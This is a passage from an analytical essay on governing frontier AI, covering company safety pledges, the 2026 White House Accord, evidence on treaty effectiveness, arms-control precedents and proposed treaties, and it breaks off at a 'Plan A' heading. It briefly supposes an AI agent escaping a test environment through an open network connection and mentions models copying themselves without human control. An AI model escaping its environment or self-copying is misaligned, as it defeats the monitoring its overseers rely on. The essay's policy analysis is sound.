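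The argument about competition has merit. In the two-state game described earlier, a player often does better by racing if it expects its rival to race, and its restraint alone may not prevent the disaster. But the new condition works badly if everyone adopts it. Suppose two developers are a month apart and each concludes that its next model is too dangerous to build. Neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, and both build their models anyway. A pause would also be most useful in a close race, when developers are most tempted to skip precautions.

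Anthropic had also pledged at Seoul to hold back any model whose risks exceeded its thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* mentions no exception to this pledge for a company whose competitors don't hold back theirs. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can loosen them and still claim to have kept its pledge. A tracker that records only whether Anthropic has published a framework would give it the same mark before and after February 2026.

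Anthropic's original promise still constrained it somewhat. Because the promise was public, the company had to announce and defend the change, which a company with no stated policy never has to do. But Anthropic could change the promise without anyone's consent, and rivals that had counted on its restraint would have had no remedy.

### New Delhi and the White House Accord

The two main sets of promises that companies made in 2026 cover different things. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India announced at its summit in February, frontier developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam promised to share what they learn about how people use AI and to test models in more languages and settings. The usage information is meant to inform policy on jobs and other subjects, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*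 (2026). LatestLY quotes the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw as saying that companies would anonymise and aggregate this information before sharing it.

Neither promise would require a developer to hold back a dangerous model, although Fortune (2026) calls both safety commitments. Testing in more languages could still reveal weaknesses in a model's safeguards. The promise about usage is less likely to change much, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies in 2025 of how people use their chatbots.

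On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which deals directly with dangerous systems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company must monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical threats during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". It must give an internal team the power to check that these controls work, and have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them. It must also appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

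Suppose an agent escapes a test environment because an engineer has left a network connection open. Monitoring should detect the escape, and the internal team should close the connection and look for others. The outside auditor should later ask why the first check missed the open connection. If the company has still not fixed the weakness by the next audit, the board committee should insist that it does. If the committee does nothing, the accord provides for no further step.

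| Promise | Main request | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models, secure weights, share information | No official monitor; academics have scored published documents |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that are too risky | No official monitor; outside groups track which companies have published |
| Hiroshima framework, 2025 | Report on risk management every year | The OECD, for completeness only |
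| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Share data on usage; test in more languages | Outsiders, from what companies choose to publish |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Four layers of internal and external control | Outside auditors, who report to each company's board |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by having an outside auditor examine what a company does as well as what it publishes. But the government has not appointed a common auditor or prescribed a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Under the accord, one company could hire an evaluator with full access to its training systems, while another could hire one that reads its policies for a week. The four clauses send the findings to the board and do not mention publishing them, so outsiders may find it hard to tell which audit was more thorough. The signatories did agree to meet and develop common standards,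 which might narrow the difference between audits.

### Do voluntary promises build habits or delay law?

Supporters say voluntary promises get companies used to doing things a law might later demand. Some of the companies that filed Hiroshima reports gave Bogen and colleagues a similar account, saying that writing the reports helped them to clarify who was responsible for what, find gaps in their policies and agree on common terms. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also records internal benefits. The OECD (2025) reviewed the first reports favourably, finding that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to assess and reduce risk. All of this evidence comes from organisations that chose to take part, which are likely to have the best practices and the most reason to praise the exercise.

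Events outside the reports provide stronger evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before either was required to, and California's legislators later used the companies' safety frameworks as a starting point for a statute. In both cases, a government body was ready to use what the companies had started.

Critics reply that voluntary promises give governments an excuse not to legislate. The White House commitments of 2023 were supposed to last only until regulation covered the same issues. That October, President Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. His June 2026 scheme for reviewing frontier models is voluntary (PPC Land, 2026). The companies' promises therefore outlasted the binding order meant to build on them, partly because they required so little that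 nobody had a reason to cancel them.

That sequence fits the critics' account but does not prove it, since a divided Congress might have passed no AI law even without the companies' promises. California and New York also legislated despite those promises. The risk of delay is greatest when leaders present a promise as enough by itself. On the day of the accord, Trump said of the companies, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," as quoted in ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

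The text he signed, however, allows that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", although it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A bill that did so would be a useful test of the signatories' intentions. A company that already has the controls, the auditor and the board committee should lose little if they become compulsory, and it would gain some protection against rivals that skip them. It might still object to penalties for honest mistakes or to having the government choose its auditor. But if the signatories fought even a bill that let them choose their own auditors, it would be hard to believe that they meant the accord to lead to law.

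## What do earlier international agreements show?

An AI treaty could oblige governments to act and still change little. Researchers have assessed older treaties by combining statistics on dozens of them and examining how particular ones worked or failed.

### Statistics on treaty effects

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records for studies that measured what treaties had achieved. They found 224, of which 82 reported enough detail for their results to be combined. Those 82 contained 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

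The outcomes were as different as trade and health, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If one treaty raised trade by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and another cut child deaths by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5, both would score 2. This puts different treaties on one scale, but a small effect measured precisely can score higher than a large one measured imprecisely.

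Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with child labour rising and human rights practices deteriorating in the countries that joined. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for breaking them.

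*Does the WTO Promote Trade?* also found a positive effect on average across 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, although some estimates were negative. A country can respond to a broken trade promise by closing its own market. That may be why trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, as Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

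In the other fields, the team compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Treaties negotiated by a few countries also seemed to do better than those negotiated by hundreds. Effects were larger when researchers measured them at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman therefore suggest that the negotiations may matter more than the law that follows. By these standards, the Council of Europe's AI convention has poor prospects, because it deals with human rights, dozens of states negotiated it, and it relies on reports and recommendations.

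The published plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already listed these comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of member countries. The more serious problem is that countries choose which treaties to join. As with company promises, some members would have acted anyway, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is. The bias can also make a treaty look harmful, as when a government that expects criticism for jailing its opponents signs a human rights treaty to deflect it. Hoffman and colleagues found that this kind of confounding was among the most common weaknesses in the studies they reviewed.

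How governments choose treaties could also explain the results on design. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and they may sign just when they are changing their policies anyway. Comparing members with non-members also misses any benefit that both receive. For example, if a ban leads companies to develop a cheap substitute, countries outside the treaty will buy it too.

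The review included only treaties among more than two countries, so it provides no evidence on the US–Soviet arms treaties, the closest precedents for a US–China agreement on AI. The review's findings are a good reason to doubt that an AI treaty would work just because it is a treaty, but a weaker reason to think that adding penalties would be enough.

### Six contrasting agreements

Averages hide how a treaty succeeds or fails. The six agreements below differ in subject, design and outcome.

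| Agreement | Shared interest | Bargain | Checking | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Protecting the ozone layer, which shields everyone from ultraviolet light | Rich countries cut first and help pay for poorer ones | National reports; air samples | Trade limits on outsiders; possible loss of treaty privileges | Worldwide phase-out of CFCs by 2010 |
| Human rights covenants, 1966 | Weak, as abuses mostly harm a state's own people | Every state makes the same promises to its people | Reports to expert committees | Criticism | In force since 1976; average effect unclear |
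| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Avoiding a race in weapons of doubtful military value | All renounce the weapons and keep peaceful research | No inspectors | Complaint to the UN Security Council | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Removing a weapon that rivals could also use | All destroy their stocks and keep civilian chemistry | Routine and short-notice inspections | Suspended rights; referral to the Security Council | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria kept using the weapons |
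| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Fewer nuclear-armed states | Five states keep their weapons but promise to pursue disarmament; others get civilian technology | International inspectors | Referral to the Security Council | Nine nuclear-armed states today |
| New START, 2010 | Predictable arsenals | Equal American and Russian limits | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | The other side can stop complying | Suspended by Russia in 2023; expired in 2026 |

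### How declarations became treaties

In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which promoted research and cooperation but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, British scientists published evidence of an ozone hole over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which set out to halve consumption of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Later changes expanded the cut into a full phase-out. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that developed countries finished it by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. Every UN member has since ratified the protocol.

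*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* calls a problem "benign" when states want the same thing and more "malign" the further their preferences diverge. Some researchers classify ozone depletion as benign for the European Community, though this is easier to say in hindsight, because British and French chemical producers resisted deep cuts during the talks.

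The protocol helped make the problem benign. It restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. From 1990, a fund paid poorer members' extra costs of complying. A few companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes, which they would sell more easily if the old chemicals became illegal. Scientists had also worked out how much ozone a tonne of each chemical destroyed, which gave negotiators an agreed unit. American officials estimated that the United States would gain many times what it spent even if it acted alone. In the two-state game described earlier, a state with payoffs like these holds back whatever its rival does.

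Scientists could check governments' reports by sampling the air. In 2018, they found that emissions of one CFC were rising although reported production was close to zero. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down. Other countries could not detect a secret AI training run by sampling the air.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights took much longer to lead to a treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1948 with no votes against, but the two covenants that turned most of it into law followed only in 1966 and took effect in 1976. Western governments gave priority to civil and political rights and the Soviet bloc to economic and social ones, so the Assembly put the two groups of rights in separate treaties. That division persists, as the United States has not ratified the covenant on economic and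 social rights and China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights.

Human rights agreements also lack the simple retaliation that supports trade deals, since a government gains nothing by torturing its own citizens in response to torture abroad. Even so, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had influence without becoming a treaty, because many countries copied its wording into their constitutions.

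A disaster can speed up an international agreement if officials already have a text to build on. In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, published voluntary guidelines on what to report when radioactive material might cross a border. In April 1986, the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Governments adopted a binding convention on early notification that September, and it took effect in October. The convention required little beyond a prompt warning, which surely made it easier for governments to agree.

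The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that soft law suits governments that are unsure about a problem or about each other, and that they can harden it as they learn. But many voluntary agreements never harden. In 2010, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers that poorer countries needed. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports on interviews in four high-income countries after eleven months and again after four years. Both times, most interviewees said the code had caused no significant change in policy. The study attributes this to a lack of incentives, of institutions to promote compliance, and of well-funded advocates.

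*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how countries first agreed on a framework convention on tobacco control, then added a protocol against smuggling in 2012. The protocol took another six years to enter into force, but in the meantime Uruguay relied on the convention when it defended its tobacco rules before an international tribunal.

AI has already had a shock, the attack on Hugging Face, though it was far smaller than Chernobyl. Within three months, the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel and six companies had signed the White House Accord, but no government had proposed turning an existing text into a treaty. The risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul might have provided such a text if the Paris summit had not dropped them.

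### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, but it set up no inspectorate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, broke it through an organisation called Biopreparat. From 1973, Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, produced anthrax and smallpox in bulk, and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles.

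In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave the United States no right to inspect the site. It could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet programme only after one of its scientists defected in 1989 and another in 1992.

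Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but nobody verifies them. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States objected that inspections could expose companies' secrets and that a country could still hide violations at sites it had not declared.

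Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit military sites and ordinary chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" within hours. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a search that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser. The routine work has gone better, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last chemical weapons that any member had declared.

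Syria shows the limits of verification. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that it had kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the Security Council.

Wasil and colleagues conclude from such cases that verification is essential. Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from oversight or transparency, but the two findings may be compatible. Transparency can mean only that governments report on themselves, as they do on biology, and even good evidence achieves little if nobody acts on it.

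The contrast between the two conventions also does not isolate the effect of inspectors. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent but can grow a pathogen from a vial, so chemical weapons were already easier to inspect. That is partly why governments agreed to inspections.

The chemical convention is more useful to AI as an example of how to regulate a technology with both peaceful and military uses. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in a suitable amount. That rule covers substances nobody has invented yet, but purposes are hard to inspect, so the convention also lists particular chemicals that plants must declare above set quantities. Such lists go out of date, and members only added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, more than a year after Russian operatives had used one in the English city of Salisbury. A similar treaty on AI might combine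 a general ban on certain purposes with a list of models or amounts of computing that governments must declare.

### Nuclear material and arsenals

Under the NPT, nearly every country without nuclear weapons accepts inspections by the IAEA. Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly accounted for material that governments had declared. Iraq let inspectors into its declared facilities at Tuwaitha while it worked on a bomb in other buildings on the same site and elsewhere. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

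In 1997, the IAEA approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on almost everything connected with nuclear fuel, from mines to research, and inspectors can visit at short notice and take swabs to detect undeclared work. Each state decides whether to accept it, so the countries that most need watching can decline. An AI inspectorate that visited only registered data centres could miss unregistered ones, just as IAEA inspections before 1991 could miss undeclared nuclear work.

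Good verification could not preserve the 2015 Iran nuclear deal once the United States no longer wanted it. An opposition group, rather than inspectors, had exposed Iran's secret nuclear facilities in 2002. The IAEA then investigated and reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept much closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance when the United States withdrew in 2018, arguing that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles and regional conduct or restrict its nuclear work enough. Iran then broke the limits step by step, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

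Nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia had the same problem. START I, which took effect in 1994, let each side station inspectors around the clock outside certain missile factories, where they could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. New START replaced this with up to 18 inspections a year and regular exchanges of data. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits, but neither could fully check the other, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

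New START lasted fifteen years and collapsed over the war in Ukraine, not because either side hid missiles. A US–China agreement on AI could end just as easily over Taiwan, however good its inspectors were.

Rivals have also tried to share safety technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Jeffrey Ding's work on American efforts to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China secure their nuclear weapons. Simple ideas were easy to share, but more complex devices required experts to work together closely, and each side risked revealing how its weapons worked. Methods for controlling advanced AI may be hard to share for the same reason, at least when they depend on details of a particular model.

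### Which conditions does AI share?

The next table compares frontier AI with five of the agreements on conditions that made control easier. The answers are rough judgements.

| Subject | Few leading producers | Easy to count | Clear line between permitted and banned uses | Slow technical change | Agreed measure of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | No | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly |
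| Biological weapons | No | No | No | No | No |
| Nuclear material | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| US and Russian missiles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Chips yes, copies of models no | No | No | No |

Frontier AI does well on the first condition. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, export-controlled nuclear goods have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Belfield says the comparison becomes much weaker if new models stop needing ever more computing power, or if developers learn to spread training over many small sites.

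Even if developers continue to need huge data centres, chips only partly resemble uranium. They emit no radiation that would reveal them, and a thief could make unlimited copies of a model's weights, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Training a frontier model is more like producing nerve agent, which needs a large plant, but a finished model is more like a pathogen. An agreement could therefore control training well and still be as weak as the Biological Weapons Convention once a model leaked.

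Civil and military uses are harder to tell apart for AI than for missiles or even uranium, where inspectors can measure enrichment. There is also no accepted measure of how dangerous an AI system is, since computing power is only a rough proxy.

The greatest difference between AI and the subjects of earlier agreements may be how fast AI changes. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention hold a full review every five years. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, the slow end of the UN panel's range, it would grow about 380-fold between two reviews. The Montreal Protocol has a better procedure, since its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without another round of ratification. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, updates its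 control lists only by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used this rule to obstruct updates, so other members have imposed new controls outside the arrangement.

American and Russian missiles met nearly all the conditions in the table, and the treaties limiting them still lapsed. The conditions make an agreement easier to write and check, but they do not give governments a reason to stay in it. CFCs met them too, but each member of the CFC agreement had much to lose by leaving.

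### Do nuclear comparisons mislead?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such works object that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, has many uses, that private companies lead AI development, and that software is harder to monitor than uranium. They also contrast today's disagreement about AI risk with the shared horror that followed the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945.

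Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ. In this view, it can provide concepts such as deterrence, help identify policies that would fail, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. Finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a good defence of the comparison as a source of ideas, but it gives little reason to believe that any particular idea will work. The comparison's usefulness also can't be tested if similarities and differences both count as evidence for it.

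*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more narrowly that nuclear arms control, though an imperfect comparison, offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building ways to check each other. That is a strong reason to study inspections and data exchanges. The paper also defends the comparison on the grounds that military AI could pose risks on a similar scale, which many people dispute, and that AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. That familiarity makes the argument easier to explain but doesn't make it more likely to be true. The paper sets chemical weapons aside to keep its argument focused, although they resemble AI more closely because both are related to many civilian technologies.

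In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them now, but nobody can know how many would have them without the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because there is no comparison case. American alliances and the cost of a bomb have also discouraged governments from building one.

Shared horror at Hiroshima did not produce an agreement, which weakens the critics' point about it. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz reports one explanation, that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Secrecy did not preserve that dominance either. Soviet spies had already taken designs from the American project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

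The NPT followed almost two decades later. According to research that Hatz summarises, it became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. This suggests that if the United States proposed a freeze on AI development while it was ahead, China would see the proposal much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. China might accept a freeze more readily once it had caught up, but by then both countries could have the systems the freeze was meant to prevent.

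## Which institutions and treaties have been proposed?

Some proposals for governing AI give the United States and China equal powers from the start, to avoid looking like another Baruch Plan. Others begin without China or treat it as one of 193 UN members.

| Proposal | Duty on members | Who must join | What members get | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN roadmap | Follow six annexes, once negotiated | As many countries as possible | Shared computing, data and training | Two UN dialogues, in 2026 and 2027 |
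| Red lines | Ban certain uses and behaviours | At least the countries with leading developers | Assurance that others accept the same bans | An agreed list |
| Certification | Regulate AI to a common standard | Large markets and chip suppliers | Trade in AI products and chips | Audits of volunteers |
| Inspectorate | Let an agency check national regulation | Countries with large data centres | Help with research and access to AI | Joint tests by safety institutes |
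| Chip bargain | Keep a certified regulator and track chips | Countries in the chip supply chain | Advanced chips | A chip registry |
| Allied project | Pool frontier training | The United States and its allies | A share in the resulting models | A pilot project |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Stop large training runs and related research | The United States and China | Supervised use of chips and existing models | A joint declaration |
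| Plan A | Keep AI below a ceiling that rises in steps | The United States and China | Chips, models and a share of the wealth | Joint tracking of chips |
| Conditional treaty | Pause if risk passes a limit | Countries with frontier developers | Assurance that rivals pause too | Audits of the largest models |

### A roadmap through the United Nations

In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) of New York University's Center on International Cooperation want the UN's yearly dialogue to produce a single framework with six annexes. Two annexes deal with risk, through common tests for frontier models and a declaration on trustworthy information. Two more would widen access to AI and set minimum standards for governments' own use of it. The last two would make national rules more compatible and set out options for coordinating the many existing institutions.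 If the compatibility annex worked, a Kenyan regulator could accept safety documents that a developer had already prepared for Brazil.

Their main argument for the UN is legitimacy. They report that 118 countries are outside existing international AI initiatives and more than 150 have no major computing hub. Under the access annex, such countries could receive regional training centres, shared computing, data in more languages and perhaps money from a voluntary fund.

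The weakest point is the forum. The General Assembly set up the dialogue for governments to talk without negotiating, and gave it no new money from the regular budget. Governments would have to negotiate the annexes elsewhere or change the dialogue's mandate. Costa Rica's proposal for common terms and comparable incident reports overlaps with the compatibility annex, so that annex may be the easiest to start with. Common tests for frontier models would be much harder, because they depend on access that only a few companies can grant.

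### Red lines

In September 2025, Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, announced a call for red lines on AI in a speech at the General Assembly. More than 200 politicians and scientists signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They wanted governments to agree on the red lines by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement and an independent body to implement the agreement.

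The call suggested possible lines without choosing among them. Some would restrict how people use AI, such as for mass surveillance. Others would restrict what an AI system may do, even at a user's request, such as helping to design a biological weapon or copying itself without human control. The two kinds need different rules. A ban on mass surveillance mostly requires governments to restrain their own police and intelligence services. To enforce a ban on self-copying, governments would have to agree on a test and decide how often a model may fail it.

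Critics object both to the idea and to its vagueness. Days after the announcement, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the UN Security Council, and he did so again in New Delhi. A list of red lines that everyone supports might ban only things that no government wants to do. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to drop contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A treaty with those two red lines would need the signature of the US government, which had just refused to accept them from a supplier.

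By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on a global list of red lines. Members also gain little from red lines beyond the assurance that others accept them, so a government that wants to cross one has no reason to sign.

### Certificates, inspectors and chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulators met a common standard. Those regulators would oversee companies themselves, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities instead of airlines. To strengthen the incentive to meet the standard, members would refuse imports that contained or depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

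Tracing AI through a supply chain would be difficult. A customs officer inspecting a car cannot see whether engineers used a model from an uncertified country to design its brakes. The threat of exclusion also works best on countries that matter least to frontier AI. If Europe refused American software because the United States was not certified, European companies might suffer sooner than American ones.

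Belfield proposes an agency that, like the IAEA, would both promote a technology, in this case AI, and check that members control it. National rules would come first. They would initially require companies to notify their governments of large training runs, later to submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually to get approval in advance, as they would for a rocket launch. Internationally, national safety institutes would test models together and the AI summits would agree on safeguards. The new agency would then monitor whether countries kept to those safeguards and, as a last step, try out inspections of data centres.

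Belfield wrote this in 2024, and parts of that route are no longer available. The summits now focus on development instead of safety, and the United States has changed its institute's purpose. China does not belong to the institutes' network, so an agency that grew out of the network would start without one of the two countries it would most need to inspect.

His version of the nuclear non-proliferation bargain gives the agency some force by allowing only countries with a certified regulator to import the most advanced chips. Suppliers would give each chip a unique identity, enter it in a registry, record every change of owner, and submit to random audits. In principle, the rule could constrain the United States too, since it imports most of its advanced chips from Taiwan. But Taiwan relies on American protection, so it would be unlikely to stop those exports.

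The bargain also loses value as countries learn to make their own chips. Chinese companies have ordered few of the best chips that Washington still lets them buy, so a promise of more chips may not persuade Beijing to accept audits.

### An allied project

Belfield's last design is a project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. He argues that it would be more legitimate and secure than a project run by one company or one state. When he wrote, no AI company could reliably defend against criminal gangs or malicious insiders, let alone foreign intelligence services. He also expected that a training run in 2030 might use as much electricity as a city of a million people, which few companies could afford.

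The project would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining private projects. Its main weakness is that agreements with adversaries would come only in the final phase. China would watch the allies concentrate their computing, money and talent for years before they offered it anything, and would have good reason to respond with its own project. The companies would also have to hand over the most valuable part of their business.

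### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They present the text as an example for negotiators and their numbers as best guesses.

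**The promise and the council (Articles I to III)**

Each member promises not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the later articles restrict the steps towards it. Anyone who breaks the training limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

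An Executive Council governs the agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. A technical body can change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for nuclear material.

**Training limits (Article IV).** The limits depend on the number of operations a developer uses.

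| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only listed methods allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ spent on retraining an older model | Prohibited |

These limits are far below current practice. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the ceiling. Governments had mostly discussed 10²⁶ as the point where extra scrutiny should begin. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. People could keep using existing models.

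**Chips (Articles V to VII).** Within 120 days, members must move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. At a realistic speed, sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners keep their chips, though some would have to use them remotely. Inspectors track new chips from the factory and check how data centres use them. The council may cap production to stop any member from building up enough computing power for a quick breakout.

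**Research (Articles VIII and IX).** Members must ban or monitor research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. The restrictions also cover research on faster AI chips and on methods of training across scattered sites. Work on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, remains unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the training limits would not last without it. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval.

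Under the draft, national agencies would penalise prohibited research, and American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who used to do such research. The draft's main precedent is a 1946 American law that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it. That precedent is uncertain because the US government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates free speech.

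Under Article X, a member that suspects cheating can ask for an inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Approval needs consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. No single member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can do that. The two leading powers would therefore have to rely mainly on the permanent monitoring of declared sites, their own spies, and whistleblowers. Members would offer whistleblowers asylum.

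**Disputes and force (Articles XI and XII).** A member must explain suspicious activity within five days. If someone seems to be building superintelligence, other members may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facility. Members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

**Changes and exit (Articles XIII to XV).** The technical body tests permitted models to see whether the limits need tightening. Only the council can amend the agreement. The agreement has no end date. Before leaving, a member must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The restrictions would end once researchers had a long record of solving control problems, which might take decades.

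The draft also describes how governments could reach the full agreement in stages. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration promising, among other things, not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential lists of their most important systems and data centres, and notify each other before very large training runs. Finally, they would negotiate the limits and test the inspections before the agreement took effect.

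By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to an incident channel, a second-stage measure, but had skipped the promise on cyberattacks and exchanged no notices of training runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement does not exist. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the risk, which is the least supported step in their argument. A leader could accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and still believe that the other side would cheat.

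### Plan A

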